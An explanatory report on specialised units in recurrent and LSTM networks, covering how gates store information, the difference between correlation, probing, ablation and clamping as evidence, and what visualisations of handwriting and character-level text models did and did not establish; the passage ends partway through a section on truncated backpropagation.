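# Specialised units in recurrent neural networks: what visualisations of handwriting and text models established

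## Recurrent networks, memory cells and what a claim about one unit says

A recurrent neural network is a program that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, its internal state, from each step to the next. Recurrent networks were a standard tool for speech recognition, machine translation and the generation of text and handwriting until transformers (the architecture behind today's large language models) displaced them in the late 2010s. Between about 2012 and 2019, researchers who examined these internal states reported that some individual numbers seemed to track properties a person could name, such as the direction of a pen, whether the text was inside quotation marks, whether a review was favourable, or whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. This report calls each number in the internal state a *unit*. Many papers call it a neuron,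 and some call it a cell. A unit's value at one step is its *activation*, and a unit whose activation tracks one nameable property is a *specialised unit*.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the interest in units to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed *distributed representations*, in which a concept is spread over many units. Jeffrey Elman published a simple recurrent network in 1990 and a year later analysed how its whole state changed as it processed a sentence. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997, and Felix Gers and colleagues added its forget gate in 2000. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, inspected single LSTM units by eye in networks trained on text. From about 2016 to 2019, much of the field trained small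 classifiers on the activations instead.

### Reading a sequence one step at a time

Take a network that predicts text character by character. At step $t$ its input $x_t$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position that stands for the current character. A plain recurrent network combines this input with its previous state:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

$W$ and $U$ are tables of learned weights, $b$ is a list of learned offsets, and tanh squashes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The state starts at zero, and the network uses the same weights at every step. An output layer turns $h_t$ into a probability for each possible next character, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the character that came next in the training text. To generate text, the network draws a character from those probabilities and uses it as the next input. A handwriting network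 works the same way, with pen movements in place of characters.

The network's only information about earlier text is in $h_{t-1}$, and it is trained only to predict the next character. Nobody labels quotations or sentiment, so if a unit tracks either, it does so because this helped with prediction, or by accident.

The plain network retains information poorly because it recomputes its whole state at every step. Graves's *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* explains that the influence of an early input decays or grows exponentially as it cycles through the recurrent connections. If each step keeps nine tenths of the influence, about 0.00003 of it remains after a hundred steps. The error signal that travels backwards during training shrinks by the same factor, so the network learns almost nothing from the fact that a quotation opened a hundred characters ago. This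 is called the *vanishing gradient problem*. Graves's *Generating Sequences with Recurrent Neural Networks* includes balanced quotation marks among its examples of patterns that need a longer memory.

### The LSTM equations

An LSTM gives each unit a second number, a memory value $c$, and changes it mostly by addition:

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g$$

$$h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The sign $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication, so each unit's gates act only on that unit's memory. The list of memory values $c_t$ is the *cell state*. The list $h_t$, which the rest of the network receives, is the *hidden state*.

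The letters $f$, $i$ and $o$ stand for *gates*, which are learned values between 0 and 1:

- The forget gate $f$ multiplies the old memory. At 1 the unit keeps everything and at 0 it wipes the memory, so a high forget gate means remembering.
- The input gate $i$ sets how much of the candidate $g$, a proposed new content between −1 and 1, the unit writes into memory.
- The output gate $o$ sets how much of the memory the unit reveals in the hidden state.

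Each gate applies the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, to its own weighted sum of the current input and the previous hidden state. The candidate uses tanh instead. The weighted sum includes the hidden state of the whole layer, so any unit can help open or close the gates of any other. When $f = 1$ and $i = 0$, the first equation reduces to $c_t = c_{t-1}$, and the memory and the training signal flowing back through it persist for as long as the gates keep these values.

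### A toy cell for quotation marks

Karpathy and colleagues call it "a simple exercise" to write down weights for a cell that tracks whether it is inside a quoted string. The easiest version has gates set by hand to exactly 0 or 1, with the output gate always at 1. Here it processes a short string with different marks for opening and closing:

| Character | $f$ | $i$ | $g$ | $c_t = f c_{t-1} + i g$ | $h_t = \tanh(c_t)$ |
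|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1×0 + 0×0.3 = 0 | 0 |
| “ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1×0 + 1×1 = 1 | 0.76 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 1×1 + 0×(−0.4) = 1 | 0.76 |
| i | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1×1 + 0×0.2 = 1 | 0.76 |
| ” | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0×1 + 0×0.5 = 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 1×0 + 0×(−0.1) = 0 | 0 |

The opening quotation mark opens the input gate, and the memory rises to 1. Inside the quotation the candidate value varies, but the closed input gate multiplies it by zero, so it doesn't affect the memory. The closing mark shuts the forget gate, and the memory returns to 0. If the output gate were at 0 during the quotation, the hidden value would be 0 even though the memory was 1, and a plot of hidden states would show a flat line. What a study finds can therefore depend on whether it plots the memory or the hidden state.

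Plain text often uses the same straight mark at both ends, and then the gates need to know whether the cell is already on. They can, because they read the previous hidden state. Let $q$ be 1 when the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ be the cell's own previous hidden value. These settings work for short quotations:

$$i = \sigma(-5 + 10q - 20h), \quad f = \sigma(5 - 10q), \quad g = \tanh(3q), \quad o = \sigma(5)$$

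At the first mark, $h$ is 0, the input gate is at 0.993, and the memory rises to 0.99. At the second mark, $h$ is about 0.75, which keeps the input gate closed while the forget gate drops to 0.007, and the memory falls below 0.01.

The cell fails on long quotations. A sigmoid never reaches 1, so the forget gate stays at 0.993 between the marks and the memory decays. After 200 characters the memory has fallen to 0.26, the hidden value is too small to keep the input gate closed, and the closing mark leaves the cell half on. Changing the forget gate to $\sigma(10 - 20q)$ fixes this by keeping the memory at 0.98 after 200 characters. Training is not guaranteed to find such weights, so Karpathy and colleagues showed something new when they reported quotation-tracking cells in trained networks.

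### Five claims about one unit

With the toy cell, the description came first and the weights followed from it. Researchers who study a trained network go the other way, from activations to a description, and the description "this is the quotation unit" can mean at least five things:

1. The unit's activation correlates with being inside a quotation.
2. An observer can predict from the activation whether the text is inside a quotation.
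3. The network uses the activation to produce its output.
4. Setting the unit to its "inside" value makes the network write as if it were inside a quotation.
5. The unit is the only place where the network holds this information.

People easily slip from one of these kinds of claim to another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models, and judged that roughly half can be read as stronger than their evidence. The fraction is uncertain because this was a pilot study and depended on judging how strong a verb like "encodes" is. The distinction behind it is firmer. Correlation and prediction can be observed without changing the network, but use and control concern what happens when someone intervenes, so no amount of observation alone can establish them. Showing that a mechanism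 is unique takes a separate argument, since finding one that works does not rule out others.

### Correlation and prediction

A researcher who prints a text and colours each character by a unit's activation can see a correlation by eye. The proper test is to record the unit over a large labelled text and compute the association. But a real association can still be nearly useless. Suppose half the characters in a text are inside quotations, and the unit's activation has a bell-shaped distribution both inside and outside them, with an average a fifth of a standard deviation higher inside. Over 10,000 characters, the correlation of about 0.1 is beyond statistical doubt, yet the best threshold on the unit classifies only 54% of characters correctly.

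To test whether activations predict a property, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and outputs the property, and score it on text not used in training. For one unit, the probe can be a single threshold on the unit's activation.

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, ran both kinds of test on LSTM networks that translate from English. One unit looked like a tense detector on the first five test sentences, with positive values on "recognizes" and "recalls" and negative ones on "published" and "held". But its F1 score over the test data was 0.56. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) The unit also responded weakly to nouns ending in "s", such as "videos". For text inside parentheses, quotes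 or brackets, the best unit in each of 15 translation networks scored between 0.37 and 0.76. These units carry some information about these properties, but much less than the coloured sentences suggest.

Machine-written descriptions have had the same problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of units in a language model and reported that they had low precision and recall.

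A single unit can also predict accurately. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy by putting a threshold on one unit of a network trained on Amazon reviews.

### Use

A probe shows what information an outside classifier can extract from a network's activations, but the network itself may not use that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. Probes on the LSTM networks still recovered tense with 78 to 83% accuracy, where chance is 50%. This was within two percentage points of the result for networks trained on the same amount of unfiltered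 data.

Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, since probing accuracy for tense fell to 61–63% when the LSTM networks started from random word vectors instead. These probes read the whole sentence representation, so the result doesn't show what any particular unit does. It does mean that finding information with a probe is not enough to show that the network needs it.

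The usual way to test whether a network uses a unit is *ablation*, which means removing the unit, typically by fixing its activation at zero, and measuring what changes. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, did this to every unit of a network, one at a time. Removing one of them cut the network's accuracy at choosing the verb form after phrases like "the boy near the cars" from 87.2% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that the network was using that unit for this task.

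A failed ablation is harder to interpret. If a network contains two identical copies of the toy quotation cell and its output layer can respond to either, removing one copy changes nothing even though the network uses both. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which small groups of units make redundant contributions to the prediction. Removing any single member had almost no effect, while removing all six members of one group shifted the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average, from a mean of 0.57. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) points out that testing every combination of units is infeasible in a large network.

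Zero also carries information. In the toy cell it means "outside a quotation", so setting the cell to zero inside a quotation removes correct information and gives the rest of the network incorrect information.

Removing a unit can also have an unexpected effect. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identified 27,122 units in a language model that statistically separate literary prose from AI-generated prose, and removing such units often improved the generated writing. The model was using them, but evidently not to write well. A claim that a model uses a unit should therefore specify what the model uses it for.

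### Control

*Clamping* means holding a unit at a chosen value while the network runs and watching the output. Ablating a unit by setting it to zero is a special case, but researchers use ablation to test whether performance suffers and clamping to test whether the output moves in a direction they predicted. Radford and colleagues held their sentiment unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. The reviews came out positive or negative to match, though the negative ones contained some positive sentences.

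Bau and colleagues had less success controlling output by setting units, although units clearly mattered in their translation networks. Erasing the 50 units that their method ranked highest, a tenth of the layer, lowered BLEU, a standard score for the overlap between a translation and a human reference, by 15 to 20 points. When they set units to change one grammatical property of the output, they succeeded in at most 67% of cases for tense, 37% for number and 21% for gender. They suspect that number and gender are spread over more units than tense is. The results show that setting units can be much less effective at controlling a translation than erasing units is at damaging it, but the comparison is loose because they chose the units for control by a different method and did not erase the gender units separately.

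Successfully controlling the output by clamping a unit can also be weak evidence of how the network normally works, because the clamped value may lie far outside the unit's usual range. Bau and colleagues found that setting a grammatical-number unit to overly extreme values produced nonsense translations with the correct grammatical number.

### The only carrier

Radford and colleagues compared their single sentiment unit, which scored 92.30%, with a classifier that read all 4,096 units and scored 92.88%. The small gap shows that the other 4,095 units add little once the sentiment unit is included. Radford and colleagues took it to suggest that this unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment, but that does not follow, because the gap would also be small if the other units held the same information.

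The direct test is to leave the unit out and train a probe on the rest. Donnelly and Roegiest did this with Radford and colleagues' network in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). On a standard set of film-review sentences, accuracy was 91.76% with all units and 91.87% without the sentiment unit. On three other datasets, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. A classifier given 100 randomly chosen units usually beat one given the sentiment unit alone. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input but left the network itself intact, so their results show where sentiment information is available, but not which of it the network uses when generating text.

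Whether a unit is the only one carrying a piece of information can change within a sentence. Lakretz and colleagues left out the two most important number units and could still decode from the remaining units, for a few words, whether the subject was singular or plural. After a second noun of the opposite number appeared, the remaining units encoded that noun's number instead, and only the two number units still encoded the subject's.

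## What was seen inside handwriting networks

Researchers looked for specialised units mostly in networks trained on *online* handwriting, which records the pen's path step by step instead of the finished image. Each step of the network matches a short piece of ink, so a researcher can colour that piece by a unit's activation. Graves said he chose such data partly because it is easy to visualise.

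### Graves's recogniser on film

Alex Graves built networks that read handwriting before he built one that writes it. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a lecture course, included a film of one of his recognisers at work. The film has four rows:

1. The characters, each appearing when the network recognises it. The network never revises an output, so difficult decisions come later.
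2. The states of some of the memory cells.
3. The writing, which the network receives as the x and y coordinates of the pen.
4. The influence of each pen coordinate on the character that is currently most active. Bochman (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks*, a set of notes on the course, explains this as the character that the network rates most likely to come next.

According to Hinton's slide, the memory cells reset when the network recognises a character. An LSTM can reset a cell by shutting its forget gate, as in the toy quotation cell at the closing mark. A reset would make sense here because the strokes of a finished letter matter less once the network has recognised it.

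Some sudden change in the hidden state is unavoidable when the output jumps to a new letter, though, because the output layer reads that state at every step. The output gates could produce such a change without altering the memory, so seeing the memory itself reset is more informative. The film shows only some of the cells, so a viewer can't tell whether the rest reset as well. Hinton did not single out any one cell or give it a meaning.

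### Which ink affects which letter

The bottom row of the film shows a quantity that Graves had described in his 2008 doctoral thesis under the name *sequential Jacobian*. It is the derivative of one output at one step with respect to one input at another step:

$$J_{ki}^{tt'} = \frac{\partial y_k^t}{\partial x_i^{t'}}$$

If the derivative of the network's score for character $k$ at step $t$ with respect to the pen input at step $t'$ is large, a small shift of the pen at $t'$ would noticeably change that score. One backward pass from that score gives its derivatives with respect to every input in the sequence.

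In his book, Graves applied the method to recognisers with 100 LSTM units processing each line forwards and another 100 processing it backwards, so that an output could depend on ink that came later. For one output at step 300, the sensitivity stayed large for about 100 steps on either side. In another example, he plotted the sensitivity of the output for the letter "i" when the network emitted it. This output was most sensitive to the end of the word, possibly because "ing" is a common ending and a following "n" and "g" make an "i" more likely. The sensitivity also spiked at the end of the sequence, where the writer had gone back to dot the "i".

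Graves warned that an output's sensitivity to an input does not show how important that input is. An output can be very sensitive to an input that never changes and so carries no information, such as a corner pixel in images with a fixed background. In the handwriting example, the derivatives were larger for the x coordinate than for the y coordinate, which Graves attributed to the x input's smaller variance after scaling rather than to the network using it more.

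A derivative differs as evidence from a coloured picture of cell states because it describes what would happen under a small change. Graves plotted the effect of the ink, not of any unit. The same backward pass also produces derivatives for the hidden layers, and he called these "potentially interesting". They could have shown how much each unit affected each letter, at least for small changes.

Recognisers of this kind are poorly suited to finding units that track the pen's position. Graves gave the network the pen's coordinates, measured from the top left of the line, so a unit that followed them might only be copying its input. His generator, however, does not receive the position.

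### A network that writes

Graves's handwriting generator predicts the next pen movement from the previous ones. At each step it receives three numbers: the horizontal offset from the previous point, the vertical offset, and a marker that is 1 if the pen lifts after the current point and 0 otherwise.

The output can't simply be a predicted offset. Partway through a round letter the pen might go on to close an "a" or drop down to make a "g", and the average of the two movements is a stroke that nobody writes. The network therefore outputs a probability distribution made of 20 overlapping two-dimensional bell curves (Gaussians), together with a probability $e$ that the pen lifts:

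$$\Pr(\Delta x, \Delta y, \text{lift}) = \sum_{j=1}^{20} \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(\Delta x, \Delta y \mid \mu_j, \sigma_j, \rho_j) \times \begin{cases} e & \text{if the pen lifts} \\ 1-e & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Each bell curve has a weight $\pi_j$, two means, two standard deviations and a correlation, so the 20 curves require 120 numbers. The probability of lifting the pen brings the total to 121. A program writes by sampling each pen movement from this distribution.

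Graves trained the generator on lines that 221 people had written on a whiteboard. An average letter took more than 25 steps and an average line about 700, so the network had to store anything that stays constant along a line, such as slant, for hundreds of steps. He tried one network with three layers of 400 LSTM units each and one with a single layer of 900.

Alex Graves plotted the weights of the 20 bell curves his network used to predict the next pen position as it processed the word "under". One set of curves was active during strokes and another at the ends of strokes, where the predictions were much more spread out because the next point after a lift can be far away. The hidden state must therefore contain some information about approaching lifts, though not necessarily in one unit.

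Graves also had evidence that the network uses its memory for style. He extended the generator so that it could write a given text, fed it a real person's pen movements, and then let it continue by itself. It often carried on in that person's style. Once the real movements stop, almost only the network's internal state can carry the style forward, so the generator must be using what it stored. The experiment sets all 1,200 units of the three-layer network at once and doesn't show which of them matter. Graves listed understanding the internal representation better, and using it to steer the samples, as future work.

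### Five hundred cells in a heatmap

In December 2016, Shan Carter, David Ha, Ian Johnson and Chris Olah published *Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network*, an interactive article in the online journal *Distill*. Ha had trained a small version of Graves's generator, an LSTM with 500 units, which the article calls cells. It was small enough to run in a web browser and produced mostly gibberish that looked like real handwriting.

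The article's first experiments concern the network's output. One of them draws 50 possible continuations from each point instead of one. To look inside the network, Carter and colleagues recorded the activation of every cell while it processed a piece of handwriting, and displayed the values as a heatmap with one column for each short line segment and one row for each cell. Clicking a row colours the handwriting by that cell's activation.

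The heatmap is hard to read with its rows in arbitrary order, so Carter and colleagues sorted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together. t-SNE usually produces a two-dimensional map, but here it arranged the cells along one dimension according to their activations over time, which ranked them from top to bottom. The cell numbers in the article appear to be positions in this ranking, so they would change if someone sorted the cells again on a different piece of handwriting.

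Before comparing cells for similarity, Carter and colleagues flipped the sign of any cell whose state was mostly negative, so that cells doing the same thing with opposite signs would be grouped together. This is legitimate because the sign of an LSTM's memory value is arbitrary. Flipping it along with the signs of some weights gives a network that behaves identically. The method is unreliable for a cell that is positive about as often as it is negative.

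Carter and colleagues also blurred the activations in time before comparing them. Suppose cell A has activation 1 at step 5 and 0 elsewhere, cell B has activation 1 at step 6 and 0 elsewhere, and cell C is always 0. The straight-line distance from A to B is 1.41, but from A to C it is only 1, so B counts as less similar to A than C does, even though B has the same activation as A one step later. If each activation is replaced by half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, A is 0.5 from B and 0.61 from C. A variant of this measure also compared how fast the activations change, so that sharp changes would line up. The version in the article uses percentiles of each cell's activation in a neighbourhood, which Carter and colleagues chose because its results were slightly better.

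This table lists the observations described in the article. The right-hand column is not from the article and shows where a network of this kind could get each piece of information.

| Cells | Reading by Carter and colleagues | Where the information could come from |
|---|---|---|
| 11–70, in particular 25 and 55 | Direction and curvature of the pen path | The current offset for direction, at least two offsets for curvature |
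| 136 and its neighbours | Horizontal position | The sum of all horizontal offsets so far |
| Around 236 | Vertical position | The sum of all vertical offsets so far |
| 242 | Position within a word | The sum of offsets since the last gap |
| Below 427 in the diagram (higher numbers) | Pen lifts | The lift marker in the input, and the prediction the network has to make |
| 494 | Whether the pen is about to lift | The prediction the network has to make |

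Carter and colleagues qualified almost all of these interpretations with "seem" or "appear". Before giving any of them, they also warned that they had "reason to believe that cells work in tandem", though they did not give the reason, and that one cell might be less interesting than a group.

Charbonneau and Shouno (2018) studied Graves's text-to-handwriting network in *Neural Trajectory Analysis of Recurrent Neural Network In Handwriting Synthesis*. So many of the network's units activated at the same moments that the researchers had to filter out this synchronous activity before they could apply their statistical method.

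Cell 136 and its neighbours all seem to respond to horizontal position, but t-SNE placed them next to each other because their activations were similar, so the neighbours don't independently confirm the pattern. Sorting any 500 curves by similarity will produce bands of similar rows, even if the curves are random noise, as long as some happen to resemble each other.

### Direction and pen lifts

A network would have direction-sensitive units even without training. Consider a unit whose forget gate is near 0, so that its memory depends mainly on the current input. What it writes depends on a weighted sum of the two offsets, and this sum can be rewritten with the length $r$ of the pen movement and its direction $\theta$:

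$$w_x \Delta x + w_y \Delta y = |w| \, r \cos(\theta - \varphi)$$

If the two weights are drawn as an arrow, $|w|$ is its length and $\varphi$ is its direction. The sum is largest when the pen moves in direction $\varphi$ and most negative when it moves the opposite way. Random weights point in random directions, so a layer of several hundred such units would respond to many slightly different directions even before training. Input from the rest of the hidden state would blur this pattern but might not hide it.

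So the interpretation of cells 11–70 is plausible, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of what the network learned. The natural comparison would be an untrained network of the same size, which Carter and colleagues did not report.

The network has to predict pen lifts. In Graves's design, the lift probability is a weighted sum of all the hidden values, squashed to between 0 and 1, and training adjusts that sum to make the prediction more accurate. The hidden layer must therefore carry information about coming lifts, but that information could be spread across its 500 units. If cell 494 predicts lifts well by itself, the training objective did not guarantee that it would.

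Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a cell predicts pen lifts, because lifts are rare. If the pen lifts at one step in 40, a rule that never predicts a lift is right 97.5% of the time. An F1 score is more informative because it would be zero for that rule, and it should be computed on handwriting that was not used to choose the cell.

### Why a cell with a long memory tracks position

David Ha's tutorial on the same model, *recurrent neural network artist* (2017), includes the code that runs it. The network receives only the two offsets and the state of the pen. The program adds up the offsets outside the network to find where to draw. If a cell tracks position, the network must also be adding up the offsets itself.

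An LSTM unit can do this very easily. Let the forget gate be 1, and let the unit write a small multiple $k$ of each horizontal offset into its memory. (The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero, so a steady input gate and a candidate driven by $\Delta x$ come close to this.) If $X_t$ is the pen's horizontal position at step $t$, then:

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + k \Delta x_t = c_0 + k(\Delta x_1 + \dots + \Delta x_t) = c_0 + k(X_t - X_0)$$

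The memory is a scaled copy of the pen's position relative to where the writing began. This is true of any unit with these settings, whatever the rest of the network does with it. The next table takes $k = 0.1$ and compares such a unit with one that forgets half of its memory at every step:

| Step | Offset $\Delta x$ | Position $X$ | Memory with $f = 1$ | Memory with $f = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
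| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The two units have the same input weights and differ only in how long they retain past inputs. With $f = 1$, the memory is always a tenth of the position, while with $f = 0.5$ it mostly reflects the last movement or two, and an observer would probably call that unit a direction cell.

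The longer a unit has to retain the pen's offsets, the closer to 1 its forget gate must stay. To keep 90% of an offset's contribution, the gate has to average about 0.996 over a letter of 25 steps and about 0.99985 over a line of 700 steps. At 0.99, a unit keeps 78% of a contribution over a letter but less than 0.1% over a line, so it would track the pen's progress through the last few letters but not along the whole line. A unit that tracks the whole line and one that tracks only the last few letters could both be described as "tracks horizontal position", and a short sample of handwriting would not tell them apart.

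Graves shifted the pen offsets so that their average was zero. Because people write from left to right, a horizontal input of zero then stands for the average rightward movement. A unit that only adds up the shifted offsets records how far the pen is ahead of or behind where it would be at its average pace. To record the actual position, the unit also has to add a constant at each step, which a learned bias can supply.

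Because the pen moves steadily to the right, a unit that only counts steps will also appear to track horizontal position. Suppose a line is 28 letters long and the pen advances at a steady average pace, deviating from its expected position with a standard deviation of one letter width. The correlation between horizontal position and the number of steps would then be about 0.99, so no one could tell a position cell from a step counter by looking at ordinary writing. Feeding the network a stroke that runs back to the left would distinguish them, because the value stored in a position cell would fall while the value in a step counter would keep rising.

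Vertical position does not have this problem, because the pen keeps returning to the line of writing. Its usefulness for generating handwriting is also easier to see. A pen well above the line will probably come down soon, and the network cannot determine the pen's height from the current offset alone.

The simplest mechanism for cell 242 is a position unit whose forget gate closes at the gap between words, resetting its sum. But the pen also lifts inside words, between printed letters or before dotting an "i". A unit that resets at every lift would look like a word-position cell on joined-up writing, where most lifts come at the ends of words. The two kinds of unit would behave differently only on words written in several strokes.

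### Picking a few cells out of 500

Whoever looks through 500 rows and reports the most striking ones will find something even if there is nothing to find. Suppose 500 units are unrelated to some property and to one another, and a researcher compares each of them with the property over 50 independent strokes. The correlation for any one unit will typically be about 0.14 away from zero, since its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{49}$. The largest of the 500, ignoring its sign, will be about 0.45 on average. (A common approximation that treats correlations as normally distributed gives 0.46.)

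A correlation that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand tries for a single unit chosen in advance, but it is ordinary for the best of 500 units. If the researcher also considers ten unrelated properties and reports the best pairing, the expected maximum correlation rises above 0.5.

Real units in one network are related to each other, so there are fewer separate chances of a coincidental correlation. But 50 independent strokes is more data than it may sound. Neighbouring steps of a pen path are very similar, so a line of 700 steps contains far fewer than 700 independent observations. The problem is worst for quantities that change slowly, because two unrelated values that both drift can be strongly correlated over a whole line.

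Choosing the cell on one set of handwriting and scoring it on another would expose a lucky pick, because its correlation would fall to near zero on the second set. Carter and colleagues published no such scores, but they gave readers a panel that let them write something themselves and watch all the cells respond. This allows an informal version of the same check, since luck would not easily explain a cell that kept following the pen across new samples. Testing on new handwriting does not help with the clock or with the direction units of an untrained network, because those patterns are real and would appear there too.

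### Experiments that are still missing

Carter and colleagues did not report removing a cell, holding one at a fixed value, scoring one on held-out handwriting, or training a second network from another random starting point. Their article was about ways of visualising a model, and they wrote that they had no "ultimate answer". Still, their readings suggest fairly definite experiments:

- If the network uses the cells around 236 to know how high the pen is, then fixing them at zero should make the writing wander off its line.
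- Holding those cells at a value that normally goes with a high pen should make the next strokes go down.
- Holding cell 494 at its value just before a lift should make the pen lift more often.
- A second network trained in the same way should also have a cell that tracks vertical position, with some other number, if this is something such networks generally learn.

The first two could fail even if the interpretation is right, for instance because other cells hold the same information. Ha released the trained model and its code in a form that runs in a browser, so the first three would require no training.

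As of late 2026, no published study appears to have run these experiments on single units of a handwriting or sketching network. Later work on such networks mostly examined the state as a whole. *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017) introduced Sketch-RNN, which draws common objects stroke by stroke, and explored the list of numbers that summarises an entire drawing. *On Predictive Information in RNNs* (2019) trained a Sketch-RNN with 512 LSTM units on drawings of sheep and estimated how much information its state held about the previous pen movements.

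Charbonneau and Shouno, citing Carter and colleagues, asked how whole populations of units produce handwriting. They had Graves's text-to-handwriting network write three texts under five conditions, four that each imitated a different writer and one with no writer to imitate. They recorded eight samples of each combination, 120 in all, then reduced the activity of each 400-unit layer to a path through a few dimensions.

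The paths differed more between styles than within one style. This was clearest in the second layer, and the differences were statistically significant in the other two. Within a single style, the letters "a" and "h" gave different paths in the first and third layers. Charbonneau and Shouno concluded that the second layer is important for maintaining a style. Their data show that style is easiest to see there, but they would have had to disturb that layer to find out whether the network depends on it for style.

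Fabi, Otte and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Efficient Learning and Compositionality in Generative LSTM Networks*, came closer to an intervention, again on a whole layer. They trained a network with 100 LSTM units to draw the letters "a" to "m". They then showed it one example each of the letters "n" to "z" and let it adjust only the weights into an ordinary layer before the LSTM. It learned to redraw the new letters, while an untrained network adjusted in the same way managed only a rather rounded "v". The trained LSTM layer must have contained movements that it could reuse in letters it had never drawn.

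Fabi and colleagues also inspected the memory values by eye. The pattern seen during the two strokes of a "v" reappeared in the first part of a "y", which starts with a similar shape. They described this analysis as giving only examples, and they did not remove or clamp any unit.

Such tests are lacking even though methods for them exist. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) estimated how much individual LSTM cells contribute to a network's output and then checked the estimates by ablation.

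## What was seen inside character-level text networks

What a unit tracks is easier to check in text than in handwriting, because a short program can label every character as inside or outside a quotation. But the researchers who first published pictures of single units in text networks judged by eye what each unit tracked. They also measured how well whole networks predicted characters that depend on distant text, but those results don't show what any single unit tracks.

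### Karpathy's coloured text

The pictures first appeared in a blog post of May 2015. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of Shakespeare, Wikipedia and the source code of Linux, and posted samples of what they wrote. To look inside, he ran a Wikipedia network over text that he had kept out of its training and coloured each character by the value of one unit in the hidden state. He described four units:

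- One was active inside web addresses and inactive outside them.
- One was active between double square brackets, which mark links in Wikipedia's source text. It stayed off after the first bracket and came on only after the second.
- One changed roughly linearly from the start of such a link to its end.
- One dropped sharply after the first "w" of "www".

Karpathy suggested a use for each unit. He wrote that the network was "likely using this neuron to remember" whether it was inside a web address. Another unit activates only after a second bracket, and he inferred that a different unit probably counts the brackets. The layer must retain the fact that the previous character was a bracket, but it could store that information across many units.

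He also said he had picked these four cells because they looked interesting, and that many others did not. He estimated that "about 5%" of cells had learned something interpretable, which would be about 77 units in the network he used for Shakespeare, with its three layers of 512 units. He gave no criterion for counting a cell as interpretable, so the figure is an experienced observer's impression. He called his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is large and mostly distributed.

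### Cells for quotations, comments and line length

Karpathy and colleagues followed the post with a more systematic study using Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain English, and 6.2 million characters of C code from the Linux kernel, which is full of brackets, comments and indentation. The pictured cells came from the best LSTM for each text. The published losses and layer sizes suggest that these had three layers of 241 units for the novel and two layers of 310 for the code.

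Karpathy and colleagues described a cell in the network trained on the novel whose activation starts high on each line and falls slowly with each character until the next line break. Other cells are active inside quotations, inside the parentheses after an "if", or inside strings and comments. Another becomes more active as the code becomes more deeply indented.

This time the colour showed $\tanh(c)$, the squashed memory value, instead of the hidden state, so a cell's memory was visible even while its output gate was closed. But the squashing hides differences between large values. If a cell added 1 to its memory for each level of indentation, its colour value would be 0.76 at the first level, 0.96 at the second and 0.995 at the third, so the deeper levels would look almost the same.

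The names given to such cells can easily be too broad or wrong. Quotations in *War and Peace* are mostly dialogue, which has more questions, exclamations and uses of "I" and "you" than the narration around it. A unit that responded to conversational style would therefore also be active inside most quotations. Deleting the quotation marks from some dialogue and adding them around some narration could distinguish the two explanations. A switch exactly at the mark, rather than over the next few words, would also favour the explanation that the unit tracks quotations.

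Karpathy and colleagues did not publish a score for any cell, though scoring the cell in the *War and Peace* network would have needed only the activations and a few lines of code. Similar units in Bau and colleagues' translation networks had scores well below perfect.

### Remembering for longer than the training signal reaches

The pictured quotation cell stays on for about 230 characters. That is notable because the training signal reached back at most 100.

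Karpathy and colleagues fed the text to the network in consecutive chunks of 100 characters. They copied the network's state from the end of each chunk to the start of the next, so information could travel forwards without limit. But they computed the weight adjustments within one chunk at a time, a common way to save computation known as *truncated backpropagation through time*. Suppose a quotation opens at character 90 and closes at character 320. If the network fails to predict the closing mark, the error can change how it handles characters 301 to 320 and how it reads the memory carried over from earlier chunks, but not what it wrote into memory at character 90.

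Even quotations shorter than a chunk often cross a boundary. If the quotation marks are 60 characters apart, both fall in the same chunk only when the first is in the chunk's first 40 positions, which happens 40% of the time.

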